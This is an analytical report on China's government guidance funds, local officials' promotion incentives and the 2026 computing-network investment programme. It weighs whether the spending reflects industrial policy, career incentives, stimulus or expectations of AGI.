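A government sponsor, such as a ministry, province or city, starts a guidance fund by setting a fundraising target, contributing part of it from its own budget and seeking other investors for the rest. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), which draws on several hundred Chinese documents, reports that most funds aim to raise 70 to 80 percent of their capital from outside investors. So a city that wants a fund of 10 billion yuan would put in 2 to 3 billion.

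Much of the outside money in guidance funds, which officials call "social capital", comes from state banks and state-owned companies. In four Shandong funds that provincial auditors examined in 2018, the government and provincial state firms had supplied over 80 percent of the capital. Sponsors sometimes attract outside investors by giving up part of their own return or agreeing to absorb other investors' losses.

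Most funds are limited partnerships. Limited partners contribute money and share in the gains and losses, while a general partner chooses the investments. The general partner may be a government-created body, a state investment company or a hired professional. In 2016 the National Audit Office examined 235 funds and found that government departments had directly appointed 122 of the management companies.

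The manager can buy shares in companies or put the money into sub-funds, which have their own managers and investors. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that 73 percent of the money passed through at least one intermediate fund before it reached a company.

Local governments usually want some of the money spent at home. Luong and colleagues cite a consultant who compared more than 60 local funds in 2017 and found that many still required half of the money to go to local projects. A few years earlier, 70 percent had been normal. Under a 50 percent rule, the manager of a billion-yuan sub-fund has to find 500 million yuan of projects in one city, whether or not the city has good ones. Luong and colleagues describe managers who met such rules with projects that barely qualified. Other managers persuade companies to move to the city. In Caixin's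 *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over* (2025), Jin Yuhang, whose firm invests in AI, chips and advanced manufacturing, complained that he felt like the "Minister of Investment Promotion".

The fund gets its money back by selling its shares, ideally when the company lists on a stock exchange or another firm buys it. Many Chinese contracts also let the investor demand that the company or its founder buy back the shares if the company hasn't listed by an agreed date. The price is often the original investment plus 8 to 15 percent a year, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute's *Redemption Rights in Chinese VC Deals*. For the founder, this looks a lot like a loan. At 10 percent simple interest, a founder who took 100 million yuan and missed a five-year deadline would owe 150 million.

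### Why twenty years can mean five

Wang finds that the funds' effective horizons are usually much shorter than their nominal 15 to 20 years, partly because national managers rarely invest directly. They delegate decisions to regional governments and private venture firms. asiabits' *Beijing's New VC Blueprint* describes a similarly long nominal term for the newest national fund, with ten years to invest and ten more to sell.

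A startup can face a short deadline even when its money comes from a long-lived fund. For example, a national fund with a 20-year life might invest in a regional sub-fund with a ten-year life. If the sub-fund invests in a robotics startup in its fourth year, it has six years left before it must repay its own investors. The manager wants a year to sell the shares, so the contract gives the startup five years to list.

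Audits shorten the funds' investment horizon further, because officials who manage state money have to show that they protected it. A director at a state-owned investment group told Reuters that investors often ask for buyback rights only to satisfy procedure and avoid liability. Reuters' *Chinese startups suffer as IPO freeze prompts investors to exercise redemption rights* (2024) reported that exits through buybacks nearly tripled to 641 in 2023 and rose 68 percent year on year in the first nine months of 2024. The main reason was that Chinese regulators had made listing much harder, so companies missed their deadlines to list.

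Mainland listings remained constrained in early 2026, according to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. Buyback clauses don't protect investors' money very well. Investors won over 80 percent of the buyback cases in a law firm's 2024 review of court decisions, but few recovered the full amount, as Caixin's *Why China's Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026) reported.

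A short horizon is consistent with AGI expectations, since an official who expected AGI within five years would have no use for a 20-year fund and would want money to reach the best teams quickly. The repayment terms are harder to reconcile with that belief, because if AGI were close and very valuable, it would make little sense to bankrupt a promising laboratory for missing a listing date. But the buyback figures cover startups in all industries, and Reuters' examples come from construction and nanomaterials, so they can't show whether AI founders get easier terms.

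### Targets, commitments and results

Published totals for the funds range from 4.5 trillion to over 13 trillion yuan, mostly because they measure different things. Some of the figures below come from two Chinese press reports, *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图* (杨, 2025) and *Correcting the Drift From Marketization in the Fund Industry* (Yue, 2024).

| Date | Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
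| Early 2020 | 11 trillion yuan | Fundraising targets | Luong and colleagues |
| Early 2020 | 4.76 trillion yuan | Money raised | Luong and colleagues |
| Mid-2023 | $912 billion, about 6.5 trillion yuan | Capital of 1,863 funds | Beraja and colleagues |
| End of 2023 | 12.19 trillion yuan | Fundraising targets | 杨 |
| End of 2023 | Over 13 trillion yuan | Fundraising targets | Yue |
| End of 2023 | About 7 trillion yuan | Committed capital | Yue |
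| Mid-2024 | About 4.5 trillion yuan | Money under management | 杨 |
| 2026 | 7.7 trillion yuan | Committed capital over two decades | Wang |

Fund targets are the largest figures and the least informative. Committed capital could plausibly have grown from about 7 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 7.7 trillion in 2026. The figures from Yue's article come from an AI-generated digest, so they deserve less trust than the rest. Investors usually pay in committed capital over several years, which probably explains why the amount under management is so much lower. The figures still don't fit together perfectly, because funds had supposedly raised more by early 2020 than they were managing in mid-2024. However, funds also close and return money, and compilers work from different lists.

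None of these totals measures AI spending. The 23 percent AI share that Beraja and colleagues report applies to money that funds had already invested by mid-2023, while the 7.7 trillion yuan total includes unfulfilled promises. Multiplying the two, which gives about 1.8 trillion yuan, therefore doesn't measure AI spending either.

The funds' results also fall well short of the promises. Zero2IPO, a Chinese research firm, listed 1,849 funds at the end of 2021. Only 26 percent had reached their target size, and only about a third had made any investment. The second figure may be too low, because the firm depends heavily on what funds disclose. Luong and colleagues report that the National Audit Office spot-checked provincial venture funds in 2018 and found that one in six had never invested. Auditors can see the funds' books, but they checked only a few dozen funds.

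Counting a fund's announced target as AI spending can overstate the spending by the whole amount. In 2016 a state-backed insurance fund and the city of Guiyang, the capital of the poor inland province of Guizhou, launched a big data fund that they expected to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan of investment. Zero2IPO's records showed that it had made no investments by 2021. Few local businesses needed big data services, so the fund had hardly any startups to choose from, and the provincial leader behind the strategy had left in 2017.

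### What the 2025 rules try to correct

Beijing knows about these problems, and in January 2025 the State Council General Office issued the first national guidelines for the funds, *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds*. Governments may no longer set up funds to attract companies to their area, and counties need approval from a higher level of government to open a fund. The State Council also tells governments not to open several funds for the same industry, force state firms or banks to contribute, or use funds to hide new debt, and it encourages them to reduce or drop local investment quotas.

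Other provisions encourage patient investment. Venture funds may run longer and take a larger government contribution. Evaluators shouldn't judge a fund by the profit or loss of one project or one year, and officials who did due diligence and followed the rules shouldn't be blamed for ordinary losses. *Alternative Funds 2025* reports that local governments have begun to write these principles into their own rules (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

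The ban on using funds to attract companies may be hard to enforce. KrASIA's *How will China's government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?* explains that many local governments turned to the funds because their income from land sales was falling and they still had growth targets to meet. The State Council's rules don't give these governments another source of money.

In June 2026 the State Council tightened the rules again. According to the rating agency Dagong, counties now generally can't open new funds, and overlapping funds should merge. Beijing was therefore restricting the number of funds during an AI investment boom, which doesn't look like a rush to get as much money as possible into AI. But this is at most weak evidence against AGI expectations, because a government that wanted a few large AI projects might also close hundreds of small, badly run funds.

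The January 2025 rules are even weaker evidence about AGI expectations. The State Council discussed the reform in December 2024 and finalised the rules in January, before DeepSeek released R1 later that month. The rules cover every industry and don't mention AI. In CSET's English translation, AI appears only in a translator's note, which lists it with aerospace and biotechnology as an example of "hard" technology.

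### Where the AI money went

Beraja and colleagues have the best data on what the funds bought. They combined two commercial investment databases with China's company register and followed the money through up to four layers of funds until it reached a company that produces goods or services. This accounted for over 90 percent of the money invested. Their data run from 2000 to mid-2023 and cover 45,419 companies with government backing, and 331,302 private venture investments for comparison.

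AI firms received 23 percent of the money that government funds invested and 21 percent of the money that private funds invested. Government funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms. That is only about 20 percent of the funds' total capital of $912 billion, so the 23 percent is presumably a share of the money that the researchers could trace to companies. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, wrongly divides the $184 billion among 1.4 million firms. That is the number of AI firms the researchers identified, and most of them received nothing.

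The researchers counted a company as an AI firm if its registered business description included terms such as artificial intelligence, machine learning or facial recognition, but also big data, robotics, data science or automation. A factory that installs conveyor controls could qualify. The 1.4 million firms had an average of 0.9 software products each by 2023, which suggests that many did little or no AI work. The companies that government funds chose look more serious, with an average of almost 20. Even so, the 23 percent is probably closer to the share for digital technology and automation than to the share for AI as people used the term in 2026. Very little of the money can have gone to large language models, because the data end about half a year after ChatGPT's release.

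The broad definition distorts the comparison between government and private funds less, because the researchers applied the same keywords to both. It would still distort the comparison if one group had mainly bought automation companies and the other deep learning companies, and the overall shares don't show whether that happened.

The two kinds of fund did differ in where they invested. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. Government funds are spread roughly in line with the number of AI firms in each province, and the provinces where they are overrepresented are poorer ones. In those provinces, local government funds also supply a larger share of the state money.

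Government funds also chose weaker companies. At the time of investment, privately backed companies had produced about three times as much software as government-backed ones. The government-backed companies then grew faster, by around 500 percent compared with around 400 percent, but their total output stayed well below that of the privately backed group. These figures don't show that government money caused the growth, since the funds may have picked companies that would have grown anyway.

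This pattern fits regional development better than a race to AGI, in which the state would want to back the strongest teams wherever they were. But Beraja and colleagues caution that the portfolios reflect companies' decisions as well as the funds'. A strong startup in Beijing can choose among investors and may prefer private money without local quotas.

Their best-known finding is that, among 4,115 AI firms that received both government and private money, the government invested first in about 71 percent of the cases they examined. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company itself than when state money had reached it through other funds, especially if the company had produced little software. The researchers think private investors take direct government investment as a sign that a company fits well with future policy.

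The funds are officially meant to invest where private money is scarce, so officials who follow that mandate will often invest before the market does in any industry. Early investment in AI could therefore reflect the mandate, or a belief that investors don't yet share. To learn something about AI in particular, we would need the same percentage for solar or biotechnology.

### AI beside the other priority industries

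The comparison can now be made in four respects: AI's share of the money, the terms, the speed and the tolerance of loss.

AI's share of government funds' investments was only two percentage points higher than its share of private funds' investments. Private investors are a reasonable comparison because they mostly want a return, so a large gap would suggest that the state had some additional reason to favour AI. The comparison isn't fully independent, since private investors often follow the state, but jointly funded firms made up only 27 percent of the private portfolio. The government funds also invested heavily in other industries. In Zero2IPO's records up to 2021, medical and pharmaceutical products were in the top group with telecommunications and computers, and together the three accounted for over 48 percent of investments.

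Guidance funds seem to offer AI much the same terms as other new industries. At the end of 2025, the NDRC and the finance ministry launched a national venture capital guidance fund of 100 billion yuan with three regional sub-funds. By August 2026, the sub-funds had signed over 25 deals, which Wang lists as covering chips, quantum technology, biopharmaceuticals, AI and other priority fields. The same fund, with the same official time horizon, therefore pays for all of these fields. On a smaller scale, the coastal city of Xiamen's May 2025 measures assign a single 5 billion yuan fund to biomedicine, AI and the "low-altitude economy" (drones and other light aircraft). A second Xiamen fund lets its sub-funds run for up to 12 years, but companies qualify by having early-stage technology rather than by working on AI.

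In December 2025, ministries issued trial national rules on where the funds may invest, which also treat the industries alike. The rules require every fund to stay within official lists of encouraged industries, warn against following fashions and duplicating projects, and don't mention AI. The final article could allow special treatment, because it lets the Party's central leadership or the State Council set different rules for particular funds. AI also has its own national fund, although chips had one a decade earlier.

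The comparison is less complete for solar panels and electric cars. The funds helped build both industries, but many of those investments date from when local quotas were higher and Beijing supervised the funds less closely. A fair test would compare contracts from the same year and city for companies of similar age.

Speed is the hardest to judge. Beraja and colleagues describe steady growth in the funds' AI investment from 2015 to 2023, which began years before ChatGPT. The years since 2023 matter most for judging AGI expectations, but the figures for those years mix state and private money. AI companies in China raised over 300 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025* (2026). Wang says that Beijing put new emphasis on early-stage companies over the preceding 18 months and committed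 hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures. This could be the kind of jump that AGI expectations would produce, but without comparable figures for biotechnology or quantum technology, we can't tell how much of it is specific to AI.

The state's share of venture capital would have grown even if the state had invested no more than before, because other investors were leaving. State-owned investors provided 82 percent of new money from limited partners in 2024, and Wang attributes this largely to those departures. Foreign investors took part in 54.8 percent of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 and about 20 percent in 2023, as tension with the United States grew. Chinese regulation had also cut off much of the private domestic money.

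The 2025 rules forgive losses from honest failure equally in every industry. Xiamen makes the managers of its fund for biomedicine, AI and light aircraft compete on performance, and the results help decide who gets more public money. Wang reports that some 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed or deregistered within two years, which investors cite as a sign of a bubble. That would be only about 6 percent of the 1.4 million AI firms on the register by 2023, although the two counts may define AI differently. Wang argues that Chinese industrial policy normally produces overcrowding and waste as it builds an industry. Luong and colleagues describe the same pattern in AI and biotechnology. Regions with few AI companies opened AI funds, and provinces with no special strength in biotechnology opened biotech funds.

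The guidance funds' record up to mid-2023 can be explained without AGI expectations. For the years since, industrial policy still explains the funds' terms well, but what explains their speed remains an open question.

### A believer with the same tools

However, an official who expected AGI would probably use guidance funds too, because they are already in place. Ministries know how to set them up, banks know how to contribute and cities already employ people to run them. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China's success in 5G, where Huawei and ZTE had advanced quickly, strengthened officials' confidence in state investment as they turned to AI. That confidence would lead them to use state investment again whether or not they expected AGI.

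The objection is right that an AI guidance fund is about as likely to exist under either hypothesis, so its existence is almost no evidence for one over the other. But sponsors can change a fund's terms without inventing a new instrument. They can raise the public contribution, extend the fund's life, drop the local quota or give up the right to demand repayment. Xiamen did some of this for early-stage technology. Officials who thought AI mattered far more than medicine or drones could have made such changes for AI alone, but in the available examples officials mostly didn't.

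Suppose the analyst from the previous section, who gave a 20 percent chance that central leaders expect AGI, learns that the funds treat AI much like other industries. She might think this was 90 percent likely if the leaders don't expect AGI and 60 percent likely if they do, since the leaders' beliefs may not affect the contracts that cities sign. The likelihood ratio is two-thirds, which lowers her estimate to about 14 percent. These numbers are again invented. If she thought central leaders had very little control over the contract terms, she would put the two probabilities closer together and her estimate would hardly change.

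A leader who wanted AGI quickly might also avoid the guidance funds, because their money passes through several layers of funds and a city finance bureau. Grants to a laboratory or orders to a state company would pay for a large training run sooner. The guidance funds can show that an AGI motive isn't needed to explain a large part of Chinese AI investment, but they can't rule one out in channels that central leaders control more directly.

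## Checking for local officials' career incentives

Industrial policy can explain why Beijing wants an AI industry, but not so well why a city with hardly any AI companies would pay for a data centre, especially after Beijing has asked cities to hold back. One possible explanation is the theory of a promotion tournament, in which local officials compete for promotion by delivering results their superiors can measure.

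### Who promotes a city leader, and for what

The Communist Party governs through four tiers: the centre, provinces, prefectures (mostly cities and the countryside around them) and counties. The Party committee one level up controls appointments and promotions (Lu and Zhang, 2026, *Career Incentives, Land Allocation, and Local Government Debt*). A city's top official is its Party secretary, whose career depends on the province's leaders.

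In tournament theory, which comes from business management, an employer promotes whoever does best compared with colleagues instead of setting a fixed standard. *Climate promotion tournaments and collaborative governance* (Zhou and Richardson-Barlow, 2026) describes how researchers applied the theory to China. In the classic version, superiors compared officials by economic growth. Later they added air and water quality to the evaluations. So if a province began to count AI projects, its cities could start competing on AI.

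Because superiors compare officials with their peers, a mayor has a reason to match a neighbouring city's data centre even if neither city needs one. Mayors also need results that provincial leaders can see. *The Limits of Meritocracy*, a study of Chinese mayors, finds that those who reported better results in enforcing the one-child policy were more likely to be promoted, but a measure of the same work that they couldn't manipulate didn't predict promotion. A data centre suits this system because superiors can check its cost, capacity and opening date much more easily than whether local firms benefit from it.

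### Does growth win promotions?

*Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) is the classic study of these incentives, covering the careers of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces performed better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average performance over a leader's time in office mattered more than performance in any one year. This gives new leaders a reason to start projects early, so that the projects add to more years of the average.

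Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, disputed this. They built a database of Central Committee members, the senior officials from whom the Politburo is drawn, and estimated what determined each member's rank. They found no evidence that strong growth brought higher rank at any Party congress of the reform period. Ties to top leaders' factions, education and the revenue a province collected did affect rank. Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. A provincial governor might need decent growth to keep his job and a patron to rise in the Central Committee.

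*Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) compared county, prefecture and provincial leaders and found that economic performance helped promotion in counties but not at the two higher levels, according to *Do networks or performance impact the promotion of Chinese officials?*, a later study of mayors. This makes sense if superiors don't know most county leaders personally and have to judge them by economic results, while loyalty matters more for people close to the top.

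Many of the relevant AI projects belong to prefecture-level cities, where the evidence on career incentives is most disputed. Wiebe, in *Essays in Chinese political economy*, found no sign that prefecture leaders with faster growth won more promotions, but Lu and Zhang find that they did. Zeng and Wong, in *Time Is Power*, argue that the usual method of looking at a single promotion is a poor measure of a whole career.

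Part of the trouble is that promotions are rare. *Promotion through Connections* (2017) uses data on provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009. A leader had a 7 percent chance of promotion in any given year, and 26 percent of the 258 spells in office ended in promotion. That is about 67 promotions in 17 years, so a few unusual careers can change the result.

The theory can hold even if growth doesn't win promotions, as long as officials think visible results help. For AI spending, evidence of how leaders behave is therefore more useful than evidence of whom their superiors promote, and Lu and Zhang's study is the most helpful here.

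Lu and Zhang looked at what happened when a province got a new leader from the same hometown as the head of one of its cities. Such ties carry a strong sense of mutual obligation in China, and they find that the city leader's promotion then no longer depended on growth. City leaders who gained a tie moved 6 to 7 percentage points of their land supply from industry to housing. A year later, their cities' debt was about 28 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Debt was growing by roughly 36 percent a year at the time, so the difference equals about one year of debt growth. When Lu and Zhang randomly reassigned the provincial leaders' birthplaces 500 times, none of the fake ties produced effects this large.

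Career pressure seems to have affected what cities built and how they paid for it, but total investment and infrastructure didn't change. If the same holds for AI, the promotion tournament might explain why a city has a computing centre instead of, say, a logistics park, without explaining much of China's total investment. This extrapolates from findings on land and debt, since Lu and Zhang didn't study AI. They also say they can't fully rule out that the new provincial leaders simply favoured their hometown allies. Economists don't yet seem to have tested the theory on AI data centres.

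### How a city without AI companies gets a data centre

The process tends to start with a slogan. After Xi Jinping called for innovation in AI and independence from foreign suppliers, officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to implement his instructions, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*. Zhejiang's Party secretary publicly repeated Xi's message, a declaration of loyalty that Chinese officials call *biaotai*. Such a declaration requires no spending, and city officials learn from it what their superiors want to hear about.

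Cities then copy one another. The South China Morning Post's *China cities feed AI economies with dedicated services* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Wenzhou, a second-tier city in Zhejiang, became the first in China to open an AI bureau. By December Zhuhai, in Guangdong province, had one too, according to Xinhua (2025). A city can learn from another's success, but three months is too short to find out whether an AI bureau works.

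*Competition in the computing power investment sector intensifies* (2026), an article on a Chinese investment-promotion website that relays a warning from Xinhua, describes the clearest case of copying without demand. A manufacturing city in the Yangtze River Delta had a small AI industry and little need for computing power, but it offered computing vouchers because its neighbours did. Companies redeemed few of them, and the rest of the money stayed unspent in the city's accounts. The article doesn't name the city, so nobody can check the story independently, but it fits what a promotion tournament among officials would produce.

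Central rules on approvals and technical standards now make it harder for a city to build its own computing centre. The same article describes two ways around them. A city can have a private company build and lease out the centre, on condition that the company also attracts investment to the area. Or it can have a state-owned company buy servers and rent them to local businesses. The head of one such state-owned company said openly that this gets around regulatory guidance. Subsidies go to the businesses that rent the servers, and the state-owned company barely covers its running costs.

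Local officials can leave the losses from a data centre to their successors. In a hypothetical city, a Party secretary has a state-owned company buy 500 million yuan of servers in her first year. The whole sum can count towards that year's investment, and she opens the centre in front of the provincial governor. The company spreads the cost evenly over five years, so if rent only covers electricity and staff, it loses 100 million yuan a year. She leaves after two years, when the company has yet to record 300 million yuan of the cost. The servers are probably worth less than that by then, because a new generation of chips arrives roughly every two years. Her successor can admit the loss, which would make his own first year look bad, or keep the centre running and announce a project of his own.

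Nobody in this story expects AGI, and neither the Party secretary nor her successor has to be corrupt or stupid.

However, local AI spending would look much the same if the Party secretary had no hope of promotion and the city was just short of money. Caixin's *For China’s Local Governments, AI Won’t Replace Real Estate* (2026), a commentary, argues that local governments see AI infrastructure as a replacement for the property sector, which used to bring them growth and revenue. It calls this a mirage, because data centres and housing differ in the jobs they create and in whether they pay for themselves, but a city under financial pressure might build the data centre anyway.

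### Beijing's warnings, from July 2025 to October 2026

In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province had to pursue the same industries. Fortune describes his remarks as a caution against excessive local investment in AI. A month later Zhang Kailin, a deputy department head at the NDRC, repeated the message, telling provinces to build on their own strengths and avoid "disorderly competition and blind expansion" (Nurmamat, *China doubles down on AI*).

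The fifteenth Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, calls for "orderly construction of computing infrastructure". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), reads this as Beijing taking back control over where data centres go. She says local governments had raced to build them to meet regional and national targets, often without considering demand or the local power supply. The wording limits local freedom in principle but sets no numerical cap.

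Xinhua's warning in May 2026 was more specific. According to the article that relays it, some southern coastal cities offered each company vouchers worth up to 10 million yuan a year, ten times the limit in some north-eastern provincial capitals. Some cities in the Yangtze River Delta paid up to half of a company's computing costs and let it combine province, city and district subsidies. Meanwhile, utilisation stayed below 30 percent. Some of these details may come from the website rather than Xinhua.

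In October 2026 the Party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines with 19 measures on research, industry and new technology. They include steps to discourage speculative or duplicative investment, according to VOA.

Five warnings in about 15 months suggest that the early ones didn't solve the problem, though not whether it was getting better or worse. One reason may be that Beijing was asking for more AI at the same time. At the August 2025 briefing, the NDRC also promised to keep issuing computing vouchers. That same week, the State Council set targets for the use of AI-powered devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The October guidelines also promote wider use of AI. City leaders can report progress towards the 70 percent target, but they have no similar measure for avoiding blind expansion. Since about 2013, promotion also seems to have depended more on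 carrying out central initiatives than on inventing local ones. This should make officials more obedient, but they can still justify building a data centre as part of carrying out the central AI initiative.

### What an analyst can infer from a rebuke

The warnings are good evidence that local governments were spending more on some kinds of AI project than central leaders wanted. Officials in Beijing had little reason to invent the problem, since it reflects badly on the system they run. The workarounds are further evidence of this, because people don't need to evade rules that match what they already want to do. This is one more reason not to treat a city's data centre as evidence of what the Politburo believes.

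Beijing objects to where projects are built and how often they duplicate each other, but not necessarily to the total amount being built. In 2026, after warning about blind expansion, the NDRC still expected trillions of yuan of new investment in computing. Central leaders may want as much computing power as the cities are building, but in fewer places and with more customers.

A rebuke for overbuilding also doesn't prove that career incentives caused it, since cities could overbuild because they need revenue or honestly overestimate demand.

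It is even weaker evidence of what central leaders believe. Leaders who saw AI as an ordinary industry would object to duplicated data centres because they had watched local governments do the same with electric cars, which is the reason Fortune gives for the 2025 warnings. Leaders who expected AGI soon would also object, because they would want the chips in large clusters. The Five-Year Plan is consistent with both explanations, since it also proposes to explore very large computing clusters, as Paul Triolo notes in the DigiChina forum. Schaefer offers a third, that Beijing wants to make fuller use of its scarce advanced chips.

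The warnings are slight evidence against one version of the AGI reading, in which leaders are so alarmed that they want every city to build whatever it can and will deal with the waste later. That version is weak, and few analysts hold it.

### A test with leaders' ages and terms

A researcher could separate career incentives from the other local motives by comparing leaders who can still be promoted with those who are too old. Officials at the rank of a city mayor generally can't be promoted after about age 57. A city with a 59-year-old leader needs revenue as much as one with a 52-year-old, and both leaders hear the same slogans from Beijing, but the older one has much less to gain from impressing provincial officials.

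The first step would be to list every AI computing project that each prefecture-level city has started since about 2021, with its date, cost and later use. Counting policies would be easier. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) found 1,343 AI-related policies from 2016 to 2022 in a legal database and counted them by province. But a policy can cost nothing, so projects that someone has paid for would be better evidence. The researcher would then add each Party secretary's birth date, the date he or she took office and the date of departure, and estimate

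Y = C + P + aE + bF + c(E × F) + error

Y is 1 if a city starts an AI computing project in a given year and 0 if it doesn't. C accounts for lasting differences between cities, such as wealth, and P accounts for anything that affects a whole province in a given year, such as a new provincial plan. E is 1 if the leader is still young enough to be promoted, and F is 1 in the leader's first two years in office.

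Suppose that leaders who are too old for promotion start a project in 10 percent of years, both early and late in their time in office. Younger leaders do so in 20 percent of their early years and 12 percent of their later ones. Then a is 2 percentage points, b is zero and c is 8 points. Career incentives would produce this pattern, because leaders who can still rise would build more and do so early enough to get the credit. If financial pressure alone were at work, a and c would both be about zero.

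A positive result wouldn't be conclusive, because younger leaders may like technology more. There are three ways to check this. The first is to compare leaders just below and just above the age limit, since a 56-year-old is unlikely to be much keener on AI than a 58-year-old. The second is to run the same test on underground pipes, which superiors can't see, and on battery factories, which they can. If younger leaders open more battery factories but don't lay more pipes, they are probably looking for visible projects in general. The third is to use Lu and Zhang's method and look at what happens when a new provincial leader from the city leader's hometown arrives. The city leader's age and tastes stay the same, so a drop in AI projects would be strong evidence for career incentives.

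Researchers can also look at what happens when a city's leader changes. If the city built its data centre to serve customers, the new leader should keep it running and expand it as demand grows. If the centre was mainly a career project, the new leader has little reason to spend money on a predecessor's achievement. We would then expect the voucher budget to shrink and a new project to appear under a new name. Researchers would have to account for leaders who left because their projects failed.

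It would count against career incentives if new projects were unrelated to leaders' age, time in office or hometown ties and instead followed customer demand or Beijing's choice of national computing hubs. But finding no difference between leaders wouldn't refute the theory. If provinces press every leader equally hard, P absorbs the effect and the test can't detect it. A 58-year-old leader may also build a data centre to avoid criticism, or to please a superior who could offer a comfortable last post.

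The sample is also limited. China has roughly 300 prefecture-level cities, so five years would give about 1,500 observations. If 1,000 of them had leaders young enough for promotion, a gap between rates of 20 and 10 percent would be easy to detect, since the margin of error would be about 4 points either way. A gap of 2 points would be too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing only leaders close to the age limit would leave far fewer cases.

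Even a clear positive result would not show whether the Politburo expects AGI, because top leaders decide what earns local officials a promotion. A Politburo that expected AGI could get career-minded mayors to spend on AI by promoting those who did. Researchers should therefore also look at what superiors count when they evaluate local leaders. The State Council's 2027 and 2030 targets concern the use of AI-powered devices, and the proposals that accompanied the May 2026 warning would add a measure of how fully cities use their computing power. Under either measure, a city leader would get no credit for helping a laboratory build a more capable model.

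## Checking for economic stimulus: the computing power network of 2026

A government that wants to support growth has most reason to spend when the economy is weak, whereas local officials want promotion in good years and bad. Stimulus is therefore easier than most motives to test by looking at when the spending happens. The year 2026 is useful for this test because Beijing was promoting a national computing network while total investment in China fell.

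### From the draft plan to the November slump

Fixed-asset investment (spending on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets) fell 3.8 percent in 2025 to 48.5 trillion yuan, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Investment in Fixed Assets in 2025*. Private investment fell 6.4 percent.

The Six Networks were already in the draft Five-Year Plan of 4 March 2026, as China Policy's *Beijing has stopped counting the money* (2026) notes. They cover water, power grids, computing power, communications, underground pipes and logistics. The Politburo's call of 28 April for faster work on all six came right after a call to expand domestic demand. In May the NDRC's spokesperson, Li Chao, described such infrastructure as a powerful lever for domestic demand in the near term and a way to upgrade the economy later, as Xu reported in *NDRC* (2026). The title of Xinhua's *China's massive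 infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026) strongly suggests that state media presented the programme as a way to support demand and growth.

Bloomberg reported the 2 trillion yuan draft plan for data centres in June, and the NDRC gave the 4 trillion yuan estimate for computing networks on 31 July. At the end of August, Caixin's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026) put the total for all six networks at 25 trillion yuan over five years and reported that the NDRC was still working out how to finance it.

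Meanwhile, economic growth slowed from 5 percent in the first quarter to 4.3 percent in the second. Fixed-asset investment fell 8.1 percent in the first ten months of the year, the steepest drop since early 2020, according to etnet's *內地首10月固定資產投資同比下降8.1%，降幅大於預期* (2026).

### Fitting the trillions together

| Amount in yuan | Period | What it covers | Who pays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 trillion | Five years | State-run network of data centres (draft) | Mostly government borrowing and state funds | Bloomberg |
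| About 5 trillion | Five years | The same network plus power grids (draft) | Not stated | Bloomberg |
| 4 trillion | 2026 to 2030 | New direct investment in computing networks | Mostly companies | Xinhua |
| Over 7 trillion | 2026 only | The six networks and related areas | Bonds, policy banks, companies | Xinhua |
| 25 trillion | Five years | All six networks | Still under discussion in August | Caixin |
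| Over 26 trillion | To 2030 | All six networks | Bonds, policy banks, companies | The Straits Times |

The 4 trillion yuan may include the 2 trillion, because a data centre that China Mobile builds counts as company investment even if the state borrowed the money.

All this spending would barely fit within the estimate, though. Tencent and Alibaba together spent about 132 billion yuan on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace they would spend 2.6 trillion over five years, and ByteDance would add another trillion even on the lowest leaked figure. That leaves less than half a trillion for everyone else, including the state network. The estimate may leave out some private spending, such as data centres abroad, or company spending may have outpaced it since July. Nobody can check either explanation without knowing who made the estimate.

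The 2 trillion yuan is also large compared with the state operators' spending. It comes to 400 billion yuan a year, while all three operators together planned about 260 billion of capital expenditure for all purposes in 2026. If the draft becomes policy, their accounts will have to show much higher spending. China Mobile's promise of more than 100 billion yuan for computing in 2027 is a small step in that direction.

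The 7 trillion figure for 2026 covers more than the six networks. China Policy reports that in March the NDRC's director included transport, facilities for drones and light aircraft, education and hospitals in the figure. Five years at that rate would come to 35 trillion, well above the estimates for the whole programme.

Much of the 26 trillion yuan would probably have been spent anyway. The brokerage China Securities, which produced the figure, put it at nearly 50 percent more than investment in the same six sectors from 2021 to 2025. So about 17 trillion would keep spending at its earlier level, and the relevant number for judging stimulus is the increase of about 9 trillion.

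Spending on computing is too small to offset the fall in Chinese investment. Investment fell 8.1 percent over ten months, or roughly 3.2 trillion yuan compared with the same months of 2025. The NDRC estimates computing investment at 800 billion yuan a year, which would offset about a quarter of the fall, and less if some of that spending would have happened anyway.

### Did the money follow weak growth?

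The decision to build the networks doesn't fit the timing of a stimulus very well. The Politburo's April meeting came just after a strong quarter. Growth had risen by half a percentage point from the end of 2025, and the leaders said the economy had beaten expectations, according to ECNS's *Consolidation of recovery highlighted* (2026). The list was older still, since officials work on a Five-Year Plan long before they publish it. Officials knew in early 2026 that investment had fallen the year before, but the March budget kept the deficit at 4 percent of GDP and the quota for local special bonds at about 4.4 trillion yuan.

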